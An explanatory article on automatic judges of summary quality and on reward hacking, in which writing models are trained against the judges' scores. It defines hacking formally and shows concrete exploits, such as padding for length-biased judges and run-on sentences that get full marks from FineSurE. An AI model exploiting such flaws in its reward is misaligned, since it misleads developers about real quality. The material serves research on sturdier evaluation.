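# Reward hacking of automatic text-quality judges, and the use of multi-dimension judges as a check

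## Automatic judges of text and what it means to hack one

An automatic judge is a program that scores the quality of a text. Judges range from formulas that count shared words to large language models prompted to grade a text. Researchers built the early ones because grading thousands of machine-written summaries by hand takes weeks. Developers now also train writing models to raise these scores. The model being trained is called the policy, and the judge's score is a proxy score because it stands in for the quality that readers would find. No judge matches readers exactly, so a policy can earn a higher score while its writing stays the same or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

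### Why summaries are hard to score

A program can check an arithmetic answer against the one right answer, but a news article has many good summaries, which may share few words and may not even keep the same facts. People can grade summaries, but Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even simple manual grading for one large evaluation of summarisers would take over 3,000 hours.

Readers also disagree with one another. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) asked five crowd workers and three experts to rate, from 1 to 5, summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. The crowd's average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts' agreement with one another was at first 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they revisited their large disagreements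 and could see each other's scores. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A judge that agreed with one reader on three pairs out of four would therefore agree with that reader about as often as a second reader would.

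### From word counts to language models

The oldest judges in wide use compare a summary with a reference, meaning a summary that a person wrote of the same article. ROUGE, the standard one, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that the candidate also contains) ÷ (all n-grams of the reference)

Counting shared runs of words can miss a reversal of meaning, as an example from Lin shows. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one two-word run with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives both a score of one third. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5, which is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom. The reference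 itself can also be poor. The experts in *SummEval* gave the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles, 3.26 out of 5 for coherence. They gave 4.16 to summaries made by copying the first three sentences of each article.

Word counting also misses paraphrase. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, two older overlap scores rank "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to each word according to its context. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word in the candidate and averages the similarities to get recall, R. The same calculation from candidate to reference gives precision, P, and the final score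 is 2PR/(P + R). BERTScore still needs a reference, and it measures similarity to that reference rather than truth.

Another approach is to fit a model to people's opinions directly. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, took a pre-trained language model and tuned it on a few thousand human ratings. The last stage of that tuning, as *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020) sets it out, minimises the average squared gap between the model's output and the human rating. Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons instead of ratings. Their reward model reads a post x and a summary y and returns a number r(x, y), and training minimises

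−log σ(r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the summary that people preferred scores well above its rival. A judge of this kind can work without a reference.

LLM judges need only a prompt, with no fitting. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three forms still in use, in which the model compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades with the help of a reference solution. G-Eval, an early LLM judge for summaries, grades one text at a time. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. They also padded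 answers that contained a list by adding a reworded copy of the list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version as better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These models are out of date, but the same kinds of error still occur.

### Quality in parts

A single score does not show what is wrong with a summary, so many researchers score separate aspects, or dimensions, of quality. Fabbri and colleagues used four. Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another into an organised whole. Consistency is whether the source supports every statement. Fluency is the quality of the grammar and formatting in individual sentences. Relevance is whether the summary covers the important points without padding or repetition. A multi-dimension judge returns a score for each dimension.

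The experts disagreed most on relevance and coherence. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, a more recent LLM judge for summaries, called both ambiguous and proposed faithfulness, completeness and conciseness instead. Faithfulness is close to consistency, and means that the summary neither distorts the source nor adds anything a reader could not infer from it. Completeness means that the summary includes all the key facts, and conciseness that it leaves out everything else. Splitting relevance into these last two is useful because a longer summary tends to be more complete but less concise. Song and colleagues present them as replacements for coherence as well, which is harder to accept, because shuffling the sentences of a good summary makes it hard to read without changing its key facts or the amount of padding.

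### Rank correlation

Meta-evaluation tests a judge against human ratings of the same texts. It usually measures rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose readers rank four summarisers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on B and C. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Spearman's coefficient, which is based on the difference between each system's two ranks, gives 0.8 for the same example, so figures from the two measures are not directly comparable.

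Fabbri and colleagues computed tau between the experts' ranking of the summarisers and the rankings from a long list of automatic measures. A few of the results:

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (combined score) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
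| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.25 means that ROUGE-1 put about 62% of the pairs of systems in the right order for coherence, compared with 50% for random ordering. The measure in the bottom row, the length of the passages that a system copied from the article, tracked factual consistency better than any of the three judges above it. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that overlap measures do well here because most of these systems, which date from 2017 to 2019, wrote little of their own. A system that copies has few chances to get a fact wrong. The measure works as a description of those systems, but it would be an absurd target because a system could maximise it by pasting in the whole article.

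### How a score steers a model

The simplest way to use a judge's score as a target is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) defines this as having the model write n drafts in response to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Sampling more drafts raises the expected score and optimizes more strongly against the judge.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a text, the judge scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that texts with high scores become more probable. This repeats many thousands of times. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser this way, with a brake. The reward for summary y of post x was

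R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives to the summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model they started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that the original model would hardly ever have written has to score very well to be worth its cost. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied, and it keeps the texts close to the kind on which the reward model learned to judge.

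Preference and ranking losses don't need a live reward. The developer collects several drafts for each prompt, has people or a judge rank them, and trains the policy to give the better drafts a higher probability than the worse ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method, works on pairs. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses a method from the same family. Whichever method the developer uses, the judge that supplies the scores is called the training judge, and a judge used only to check the result is called a held-out judge.

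### What counts as reward hacking

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which the NeurIPS conference published under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. It concerns two reward functions, which one can read as the judge and the readers. Write J₁(π) for the average score that policy π earns from the judge, and J₂(π) for the average score it would earn from readers. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

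J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the judge's score, but readers like the text less. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its score never makes readers like the text less.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the robot earns a point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more points than another while being worth less to the owner. If it earns a point for the attic alone, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more points than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. So a proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable, as long as what it leaves out never outweighs what it counts.

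That condition is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in finite decision problems, when all policies that act with some randomness are considered, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every one of them exactly as the true reward does. Language models choose their words with some randomness, and no judge ranks texts exactly as readers do, so in practice one should assume that every judge of text is hackable. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, so Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the policies or the amount of optimisation.

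The definition requires only that a bad move exists, not that training will make it, and the paper notes that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Later definitions depend on the result of optimisation. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the 2022 definition. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for a turning point beyond which more optimisation still raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. For summaries, it makes sense to also count cases where quality stays the same, because a developer who has paid for training and got higher scores on equally good summaries has also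 been misled.

Some writers use "reward hacking" in a different sense. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task given in a user's prompt. Only the first is relevant when a policy trains on a judge's scores.

### When an error becomes a hack

Judges make errors even when nobody optimises against them. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between families of LLM judge. Llama and two other models favoured expanded answers, a Claude model slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

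An error like this does limited harm when the judge scores a fixed batch of summaries. A padded summary occasionally beats a better short one, and the averages shift a little. During training, however, each update makes high-scoring texts more common, including those that score high by mistake, so a flaw that affected one summary in twenty can come to affect most of them. At that point the error has become a hack. Its form depends on the judge, so the same policy would drift towards padding under one judge and towards clipped answers under another.

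A judge can also fail on a trained model's output without being hacked. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed with their labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from ordinary supervised models, but on only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, when the summaries came from the policy they had trained on human feedback. That policy had never received a ROUGE score as reward. Its summaries were better than the supervised models', but word overlap no longer predicted which of them labellers would prefer.

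### One object, two communities

Machine-learning papers usually call a judge used in training a reward model, and one used to report on finished systems an evaluation metric. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that these are the same kind of object, because each takes in generated text and returns a quality score meant to agree with people's judgments. They also share faults, such as giving higher scores to longer or more confident text. In use, though, metrics tend to measure one narrow, publicly defined aspect of quality, and usually give a continuous score. Reward models have to cover many tasks, often reflect one company's policy on matters such as refusals, and are mostly tested on picking the better of two texts.

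The two fields rarely cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model work. The figures are rough because Gehrmann used keywords in titles and abstracts to assign cited papers to fields, but the gap is large.

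Two small experiments suggest the drawbacks of this separation. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, on the hard part of a translation test for reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. But it did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English (for example, 59% against 77% from Chinese), so the result is a better reason to try old metrics than to prefer them. The second experiment tested how well models judge whether a source article supports a summary. A dedicated model reached a correlation of 0.59 with human raters, compared with 0.50 for the best LLM judge, but it had been trained on ratings from the same collection. Perhaps more telling, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two judges that agree this often may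 well share mistakes, which would make one less useful as a check on the other.

Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Once developers use a metric as a reward, it is no longer a good measure of the models they train on it. A merged field might also lead everyone to optimise for the same few benchmarks.

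## How G-Eval and FineSurE turn a summary into scores

G-Eval and FineSurE can run on the same language model but use it differently. G-Eval has the model read a summary and rate it on each dimension. FineSurE has the model make many small decisions, such as whether a summary contains a particular fact, and uses a formula to turn the counts into scores. A policy trained on one judge will therefore learn to exploit different judging mistakes from a policy trained on the other.

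### Rating a summary with G-Eval

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) built the *G-EVAL* judge from a prompt and a short calculation. The prompt first describes the task, which is to rate one summary of a news article on one measure. It then gives the criterion, which for coherence follows the definition in SummEval.

The language model writes the next part itself. The researchers give it the task and the criterion, add the words "Evaluation Steps:", and let it continue. For coherence it produced three steps:

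1. Read the article and identify the main topic and key points.
2. Check whether the summary covers them and presents them in a clear and logical order.
3. Give a score from 1 to 5.

These steps stay in the prompt for every summary. Liu and colleagues call them a chain of thought, although that term usually means reasoning a model writes before it answers, and here the model writes no reasoning about the summary it is scoring. The prompt ends with the article, the summary, and a form that names the dimension and leaves a blank for the model to fill in with a number. Scoring four dimensions takes four separate prompts.

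A bare number from 1 to 5 makes a poor score. Liu and colleagues found that models usually give whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, and that one number, such as 3, often dominates. Many summaries of different quality then tie. G-Eval gets round this by using the probability that the model assigns to each possible rating:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

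Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05 to the ratings 1 to 5. The score is the sum of each rating times its probability, or 0.05 + 0.20 + 1.50 + 1.20 + 0.25 = 3.2. A second summary with probabilities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05 scores 2.8. The most likely rating is 3 for both summaries, so the whole-number method would give both a 3.

GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them. They ran the same prompt 20 times at temperature 1, a setting at which the model picks each answer at random according to its own probabilities, and counted how often each rating came up. In the first example above, 20 runs might give one 1, two 2s, ten 3s, six 4s and one 5. The score is the average of the 20 ratings, again 3.2. This estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.2 when the ratings are this spread out.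 The gap between 3.2 and 2.8 is therefore only a little larger than the difference one would expect between two sets of 20 runs on the same summary.

Errors can arise before any of this arithmetic. The second step for coherence is to check whether the summary covers the key points, but in SummEval coverage belongs to relevance. A well-organised summary that leaves out an important fact could therefore lose marks for coherence. The rating is an overall impression, and the output doesn't show which sentence raised or lowered it. Averaging can also hide uncertainty, because equal probabilities on 1 and 5 give the same 3.0 as all the probability on 3. G-Eval also tends to favour text written by language models.

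### What each part of G-Eval contributes

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on the expert ratings in SummEval, using Spearman's coefficient to measure how well the judge's ranking of individual summaries matched the experts'. Ranking individual summaries is harder than ranking whole summarisers, as Fabbri and colleagues did, because averaging a summariser's scores over 100 articles smooths out mistakes on single summaries. They compared G-Eval with other judges, including UniEval, a smaller model trained for the task and the best of the earlier judges.

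| Judge | Average correlation over four dimensions |
|---|---|
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 |
| The same, without the probabilities | 0.502 |
| The same, without the evaluation steps | 0.500 |
| GPT-4 with only a request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 |
| UniEval | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.165 |

These results are from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how well today's models would do, but they are still useful for comparing the parts of the method. The evaluation steps and the probabilities each added little more than 0.01. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 added 0.11, and GPT-4 with almost no instructions did about as well as UniEval. Most of G-Eval's lead over earlier judges therefore came from its language model.

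The paper reports an average correlation of 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4, but the mean of its figures for the four dimensions (0.582 for coherence, 0.507 for consistency, 0.506 for fluency and 0.547 for relevance) is 0.536. The means for the versions without the probabilities and without the steps are 0.519 and 0.520, so each part still adds slightly less than 0.02. The mean for the bare request is 0.465, which puts it just below UniEval, while its reported average puts it just above.

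On Kendall's tau, the other rank measure, the version without probabilities scored higher, at 0.446 against 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties and therefore regard the higher figure as misleading. Their calculation counts a tied pair as neither right nor wrong, so a judge that gives two similar summaries the same whole number avoids the risk of ranking them wrongly. A developer who selects the best of several drafts needs a judge that can rank close pairs.

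### One yes/no question per dimension

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built UniEval around yes/no questions. To score coherence, they give the model the document and the summary and ask whether the summary is coherent. The score is

P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the summary scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. UniEval uses a different question for each dimension. For consistency and fluency, it scores each sentence and averages the results.

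Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers needed for training, so Zhong and colleagues made 30,000 examples of their own for each dimension. They used reference summaries as the good examples and damaged copies of them as the bad ones. For coherence they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and for relevance they replaced several. For consistency they changed names or numbers, or swapped words for their opposites. For fluency they repeated, deleted or shuffled a run of words.

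UniEval's mistakes can come from both its good and its bad training examples. The good examples depend on the references, which can be poor. The bad ones teach the model to recognise particular kinds of damage, which may not resemble the faults of real summarisers. The damage used for coherence is also nearly the same as the damage used for relevance. Zhong and colleagues trained one version of the model on relevance alone, and its scores correlated at 0.463 with the experts' relevance ratings but at 0.543 with their coherence ratings. A version trained on coherence alone reached 0.546 on coherence. The relevance version therefore measured coherence better than relevance, and almost as well as the coherence version did. A developer who went by the names alone would mistake the two scores for separate checks.

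### Counting key facts with FineSurE

Song and colleagues designed FineSurE to give scores that a developer could trace to particular sentences. It starts with a list of key facts, each a short sentence with a single piece of information involving at most two or three people, places or other things. Song and colleagues recommend that people write the list, because which facts are key depends on how the summary will be used. For example, a summary of a medical consultation needs the symptoms and the recommended treatment, while a summary of a sales call needs the customer's problem and what the company will do about it. Otherwise, a language model extracts up to 16 key facts from a reference summary. In that case FineSurE still needs a reference, but it doesn't compare wording as ROUGE does.

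The language model then receives the key facts and the summary, with the sentences numbered. For each key fact it answers yes or no to whether a reader could infer the fact from the summary. If the answer is yes, it also gives the numbers of the relevant sentences. Two fractions follow from these answers:

completeness = key facts found in the summary ÷ all key facts

conciseness = sentences that match at least one key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary

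To score faithfulness, the model uses a separate prompt to compare each summary sentence with the source and assign it to one of nine categories: seven types of factual error, "other error" or "no error". The score is the share of sentences with no error.

Take an invented article about a bridge, with four key facts:

1. The council has closed Mill Bridge.
2. An inspection found cracks in the bridge.
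3. Repairs will cost £2 million.
4. The bridge will reopen in May.

A summariser writes: "The council has closed Mill Bridge after an inspection found cracks. Repairs will cost £2 million. The bridge dates from 1890." The first sentence matches key facts 1 and 2, and the second matches key fact 3. Key fact 4 is missing, so completeness is 3/4, or 0.75. The last sentence matches no key fact, so conciseness is 2/3, or 0.67. If the article gives the date 1890, all three sentences are accurate and faithfulness is 1.0.

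Each stage can introduce an error. The list of key facts may be wrong, and then even perfect matching gives the wrong score. Song and colleagues found that FineSurE's completeness scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with human scores when people wrote the key facts, but 0.57 when GPT-4 extracted them. For conciseness, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.44. Pearson correlations also run from −1 to 1, but they take account of the size of the scores as well as their order. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) also found that extracted key facts can be wrong. They had GPT-4 extract key facts directly from source texts and removed those that at least two of three other language models rejected. Human annotators still rejected 164 of the remaining 2,673, about 6%.

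Deciding whether a summary contains a key fact also takes judgment. In one news summary that Song and colleagues examined, people found eight of the ten key facts and FineSurE found seven. The disputed fact was that prosecutors say there is evidence. The summary mentioned DNA evidence and an autopsy but not prosecutors, so FineSurE's stricter reading is defensible. G-Eval's completeness score of 2 out of 5 for the same summary is much harder to defend. Across the whole test collection, FineSurE's matches agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 and 0.66).

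Finally, the formula gives every key fact the same weight. In the bridge example, a summary that leaves out the closure and one that leaves out the cost of repairs both get 0.75 for completeness, though most readers would find the first much worse. Lee, Yun and colleagues list this as a limitation of their human scores, which use the same fractions.

### Full marks for a run-on sentence

Completeness and conciseness appear to keep each other in check, since padding lowers one and leaving facts out lowers the other. But one kind of bad summary gets past both. Consider this version of the bridge story:

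The council has closed Mill Bridge, which dates from 1890, after an inspection found cracks. Repairs will cost £2 million, and the bridge will reopen in May.

The summary contains all four key facts, so its completeness is 4/4. Its only sentence matches a key fact, so its conciseness is 1/1, even though that sentence includes the date that lowered the earlier version's conciseness by a third. Tidying the summary into five short sentences, one for each key fact and one for the date, would lower its conciseness to 4/5.

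FineSurE's conciseness score counts sentences and ignores their length, so adding detail to a sentence that already contains a key fact does not lower the score. Training a policy on completeness and conciseness would therefore reward joining sentences together, and neither score would limit how long they became. This is a deduction from the formulas rather than an experimental result. It holds for any list of key facts, assuming the language model matches the facts correctly.

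A fluency score would catch the run-on sentence because it covers grammar. Coherence would be a weaker check, since there is only one sentence to organise. FineSurE scores neither. Song and colleagues left fluency out because modern language models usually write fluently. That is a fair reason when the judge only compares finished systems, but a policy in training may lose good qualities that the reward doesn't measure. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, which trains a summariser on FineSurE's scores, names fluency and the coherence of the whole text as qualities that such a scorer may miss. A fluency score might still be high for a very long sentence with correct grammar, so it would help to count words too.

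Faithfulness offers some protection against the run-on sentence, but only by accident. FineSurE's fact check has a category for grammatical errors, but it covers only sentences so badly formed that they have no meaning, and the run-on sentence is easy to understand. However, a single false detail would drop faithfulness from 1.0 to 0, because the summary's only sentence would then be wrong. A policy that is also rewarded for faithfulness therefore takes a risk by packing everything into one sentence, but it benefits whenever the facts are right.

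When a summariser's output is so malformed that the software can't extract a summary from it, Song and colleagues assign 1.0 for faithfulness and 0 for the other two dimensions, reasoning that an empty summary contains no false statements. The rule is logical, but it would make faithfulness a bad reward by itself, since a policy could get a perfect score by writing nothing usable.

### Fitting G-Eval to the same dimensions

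G-Eval's usual four dimensions differ from FineSurE's three, which makes the two judges hard to compare, so Lee, Yun and colleagues rewrote G-Eval's prompts and called the result G-Eval+. G-Eval+ keeps G-Eval's format for completeness and conciseness, with a definition, a few evaluation steps and a rating from 1 to 5. For faithfulness, the model instead answers yes or no to whether the document supports each summary sentence, and the score is the percentage of yes answers.

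G-Eval+ scores completeness and conciseness quite differently from FineSurE, even though the dimensions have the same names. It has no list of key facts, so the model chooses which points are important and leaves no record of its choice. When a score is wrong, the single number doesn't show whether the cause was a poor choice of key points, a careless comparison or a tendency to give 4s. The advantage is that the model can consider the wording of the whole summary. The G-Eval+ definition of conciseness mentions clear language and redundant information, so the model could mark down the run-on sentence about the bridge, though nothing in the method ensures that it would.

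Two experiments gave different results on whether rewriting the prompt helps. In the earlier one, Song and colleagues used almost the same wording, and the correlation with human completeness scores went from 0.31 to 0.30. It rose to 0.55 only when they gave the model the human-written key facts. Lee, Yun and colleagues used G-Eval's coherence score as the nearest substitute for a completeness score, and on news articles the correlation rose from 0.35 with that score to 0.57 with the new completeness score. The source of the key facts may explain part of the difference. In the first experiment, the human scores were based on key facts from a reference summary that the judge was not given. In the second, GPT-4-turbo proposed the key facts after reading the article and was also the judge. People checked the list but could only remove facts, so the judge's scores may have matched the human scores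 partly because both depended on which facts GPT-4-turbo selected as important.

G-Eval+ checks faithfulness with a yes/no prompt nearly identical to a basic prompt that Song and colleagues tried while designing FineSurE. They measured that prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of how often the judge flags a sentence that has an error and how often it passes a sentence that has none. With the open model Llama 3 70B, the basic prompt scored 92.9% and FineSurE's final prompt, with its nine categories and written reasons, scored 92.0%. The categories are meant to explain errors, but they do so unreliably. When GPT-4 had to name the type of error, it was right 42% of the time on average across the seven types, compared with 14% for random guessing.

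*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* uses G-Eval+ to check its FineSurE-trained summariser. Agreement between the two judges on completeness or conciseness is informative because FineSurE calculates these scores by counting, while G-Eval+ assigns a rating. Agreement on faithfulness is weaker evidence, especially if the same language model runs both judges, because both depend on the model's ability to compare a sentence with the source.

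### Replacing ratings with a checklist

Another way to avoid vague ratings is to break a dimension into many narrow questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *CheckEval* that a language model has no clear basis for choosing between a 3 and a 4 for something as broad as fluency. In their method, people first divide each dimension into parts. Fluency, for instance, becomes formatting, grammar, completeness of sentences and readability. People then write a few yes/no questions for each part, such as whether all words are spelled correctly.

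GPT-4o expands the list by adding questions from a different angle, such as whether all the sentences are complete, and more detailed questions, such as whether the names of people and places are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then filters out questions that repeat others, stray from the definition of the dimension, or have a "yes" that doesn't indicate better writing. To score a text, the judge answers every question, and the score is the share of answers that are yes, so fifteen out of twenty gives 0.75. Scoring the 1,600 summaries in SummEval with GPT-4o cost about $22.

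The yes-or-no answers make it easy to see how a score was reached. In one example, a chatbot's reply got a yes on seven of eight questions about how natural it sounded, for a score of 0.88. It got a no only on whether each sentence related directly to the topic. Human raters gave the reply the highest mark, while G-Eval gave it 2 out of 5.

Lee, Kim and colleagues also found that checklists made different language models agree more. Across 12 models on SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.48 with CheckEval and 0.09 with G-Eval. The comparison is somewhat unfair to G-Eval because Lee, Kim and colleagues took one rating per text at temperature 1, while Liu and colleagues averaged 20 with GPT-4. Random variation therefore accounts for some of the disagreement. With GPT-4 Turbo, the two methods correlated almost equally with the experts' ratings, at 0.52 for CheckEval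 and 0.51 for G-Eval.

CheckEval is most likely to go wrong in its list of questions. When Lee, Kim and colleagues let a language model choose the parts of a dimension, the results often drifted from the benchmark's definition, so they gave that job to people. A less obvious problem is that every question counts equally, so a quality's weight depends on how many questions mention it. In the chatbot example, four of the eight questions are about clear wording and only one is about staying on topic, so a clear, polite, off-topic reply could still score 0.88.

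A checklist can also follow a written definition too closely. SummEval defines fluency by errors in formatting, capitals and grammar, but Lee, Kim and colleagues observed that its human raters often cared more about whether the text was easy to read. CheckEval followed the written definition, and on poor summaries its fluency scores matched the raters' less well than G-Eval's did. Yes/no answers also lose detail. Neither answer properly describes a long text that is good in its first half and confused in its second. Very weak replies in the chatbot data tended to fail nearly every question about whether they drew on the facts provided, so their scores were almost the same even where people saw differences between them. In training, scores like these would give a poor policy little indication of which of its drafts was better.

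## How far one LLM judge agrees with readers on quality

Before any policy trains on its scores, a good LLM judge usually agrees moderately well with people about the quality of summaries, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 in the better recent tests. Agreement is lower for longer documents and for some dimensions. A judge that does well across a whole collection can also be poor at choosing between drafts of the same summary, which best-of-n sampling requires.

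### Recent comparisons with human ratings

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces MSumBench, a test collection built from 150 documents, 25 each of news articles, government reports, medical papers, interviews, meetings and booking conversations. Eight summarisers wrote summaries in English, and seven of them also summarised Chinese translations, for a total of 2,250 summaries. Three crowd workers checked each summary sentence for factual errors and decided which key facts each summary contained. The researchers used these answers to calculate the same three scores as FineSurE. Four language models also judged the summaries. The table gives each judge's Pearson correlation with the human scores, for English and then for Chinese.

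| Judge | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

No judge was best on every dimension. In English, Qwen had the highest correlation on faithfulness and the lowest on the other two dimensions, so a developer who picks a judge for one dimension can't assume its scores on the others are as good.

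The test probably overstates how well the judges agree with readers, because one of the eight summarisers, an older model called mT5, was very poor. Its English summaries averaged 12% for faithfulness and 4% for completeness, while the large language models averaged 84% to 89% and 37% to 55%. Almost any judge can tell summaries that bad from the rest, which raises the correlation between the judges' scores and the readers'.

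The crowd workers also had help from Llama 3.1 70B. When matching key facts, they saw the model's verdict and a short reason for it, so the human scores may be biased towards a language model's judgments. When checking for factual errors, they saw an argument for the sentence from one copy of the model, an argument against it from another, and a review of both arguments from a third. Min and colleagues chose this debate format because of a problem in UniSumEval, where workers saw a single machine verdict. When two specialists rechecked a sample of those labels, 95% of the workers' mistakes matched the machine's verdict.

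Agreement also depends on the kind of document. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small open models as judges on seven collections with human ratings, measuring agreement with Kendall's tau. The judges' correlations with human ratings of factual accuracy were between 0.53 and 0.78 for summaries of the news articles in SummEval, but between −0.12 and 0.34 for summaries of scientific papers. All three had slightly negative correlations on whether summaries of government reports covered the important content. SummaC, an older judge that uses a smaller model to test whether the source supports each sentence, reached 0.70 on the accuracy of the scientific summaries.

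The papers and reports were about thirteen times as long as the news articles. Nguyen and colleagues give their length as around 27,000 words, but they also give an average of 343 words for SummEval's short news summaries, so these counts are probably in characters. The papers would then be only about 4,500 words long, well within what these models can process. Larger models may do better, but a good result on news is weak evidence about anything longer.

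Judging by their significance levels, the figures for news and for long documents also seem to come from ranking whole summarisers. Only 12 summarisers were ranked on the long documents, so a few changes in rank would change tau a lot. For Reddit posts, where the figures must come from comparing individual summaries, the same judges' agreement with readers was only 0.20 to 0.35 on accuracy and 0.05 to 0.20 on coherence.

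Newer models still agree with experts more on some dimensions than on others. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied G-Eval's scoring to SummEval with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which falls when a judge is consistently harsher than the experts, unlike a rank correlation. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, both worse than chance.

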